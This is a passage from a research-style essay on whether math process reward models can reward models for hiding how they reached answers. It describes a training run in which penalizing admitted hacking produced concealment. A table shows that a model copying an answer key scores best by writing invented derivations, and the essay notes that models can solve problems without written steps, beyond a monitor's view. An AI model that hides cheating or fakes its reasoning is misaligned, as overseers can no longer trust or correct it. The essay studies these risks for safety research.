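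That reassurance is now weaker. Pachocki and colleagues reported in November 2026 that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Vincent Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. The test also measures only whether a model can change its reasoning on request. The effect of Google's penalty did not depend on that ability, because training made the incriminating words less likely. OpenAI acknowledged that low control would not protect reasoning from direct optimization.

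### Penalizing a confession and scoring a step

The model in Google's run was punished for revealing that it was hacking, while a math PRM gives low scores to wrong steps. What a model can do to raise its PRM score determines whether Google's result is a warning about math PRMs.

Suppose a model can reach the right answer to the minibus problem either by working it out or by finding the answer key in a file. The table shows how two graders would probably treat what it writes. An answer check would reward all four cases equally.

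| What led to the answer | What the model writes | Monitor that penalizes admitted cheating | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct calculations | The same calculations | No penalty | High score |
| Four calculations, one of them wrong | The same calculations | No penalty | Low score |
| The answer key | "The key gives 3, so the answer is 3." | Penalty | Low score |
| The answer key | Four correct calculations | No penalty | High score |

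A model that used the key does better under either grader if it writes the fourth text instead of the third. A PRM can therefore reward concealment even though its labels have nothing to do with honesty. This happens whenever the grader would mark down how the model actually reached its answer. Ordinary math training has no key to find, but a model might guess, recall the answer from its training data, or assume that a pattern in a few small cases always holds. Writing "I'm guessing that this pattern continues" would lower its score, and an honest account of a false start might too. A tidy derivation added afterward would not lower the score, particularly if the PRM favors fluent text.

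The two kinds of grading differ most in the second row. A model can leave out a confession without changing anything else it does, but correcting a wrong sum changes the steps that follow. If the model writes 42 people when the correct number is 40, it divides 42 by 15 in the next step, because it reads its own earlier text as it writes. To get a better score it has to write 40, and the rest of the solution then uses 40. The graded text is part of the calculation, so improving the text improves the reasoning. OpenAI had this case in mind in 2023, and results about penalized confessions provide little evidence against it.

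A PRM can also expose some unfaithful reasoning by accident. If a hint leads a model to a wrong answer and the model invents an argument for it, the argument must contain a mistake, which a good PRM could find. If the hint is right, the invented argument can be sound, and then checking the mathematics will not reveal that it was invented.

The second row is more reassuring if the model needs to write its working down, and for many problems it no longer does. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a math problem models could solve without writing any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. In the study's abstract, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026)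 write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Such a student would solve the minibus problem in seconds. A model like Astra doesn't need any of the four written steps to solve it, so a PRM that scored them might be grading an explanation rather than the reasoning that produced the answer. The same would be true of most GSM8K problems and many MATH problems. Step scores are more likely to affect the real reasoning when the model can't solve the problem without writing.

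The experiments that trained models on math PRMs, from DeepMind's in 2022 to those of Cheng's and Tiwari's teams, measured right answers, wrong steps and exploits of the grader, but not faithfulness. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with answer checks alone and one with step scores added. Researchers could then change a number partway through each model's working and let it continue. If they changed the 40 in the minibus solution to 50, a model that relied on its written steps would change its answer from three minibuses to four, while one that had already settled on its answer would not. They could also repeat Anthropic's hint test on both copies. If the copy trained on step scores followed its written numbers less often, or mentioned fewer of the hints it used, Korbak and colleagues' worry would apply to mathematics as well.
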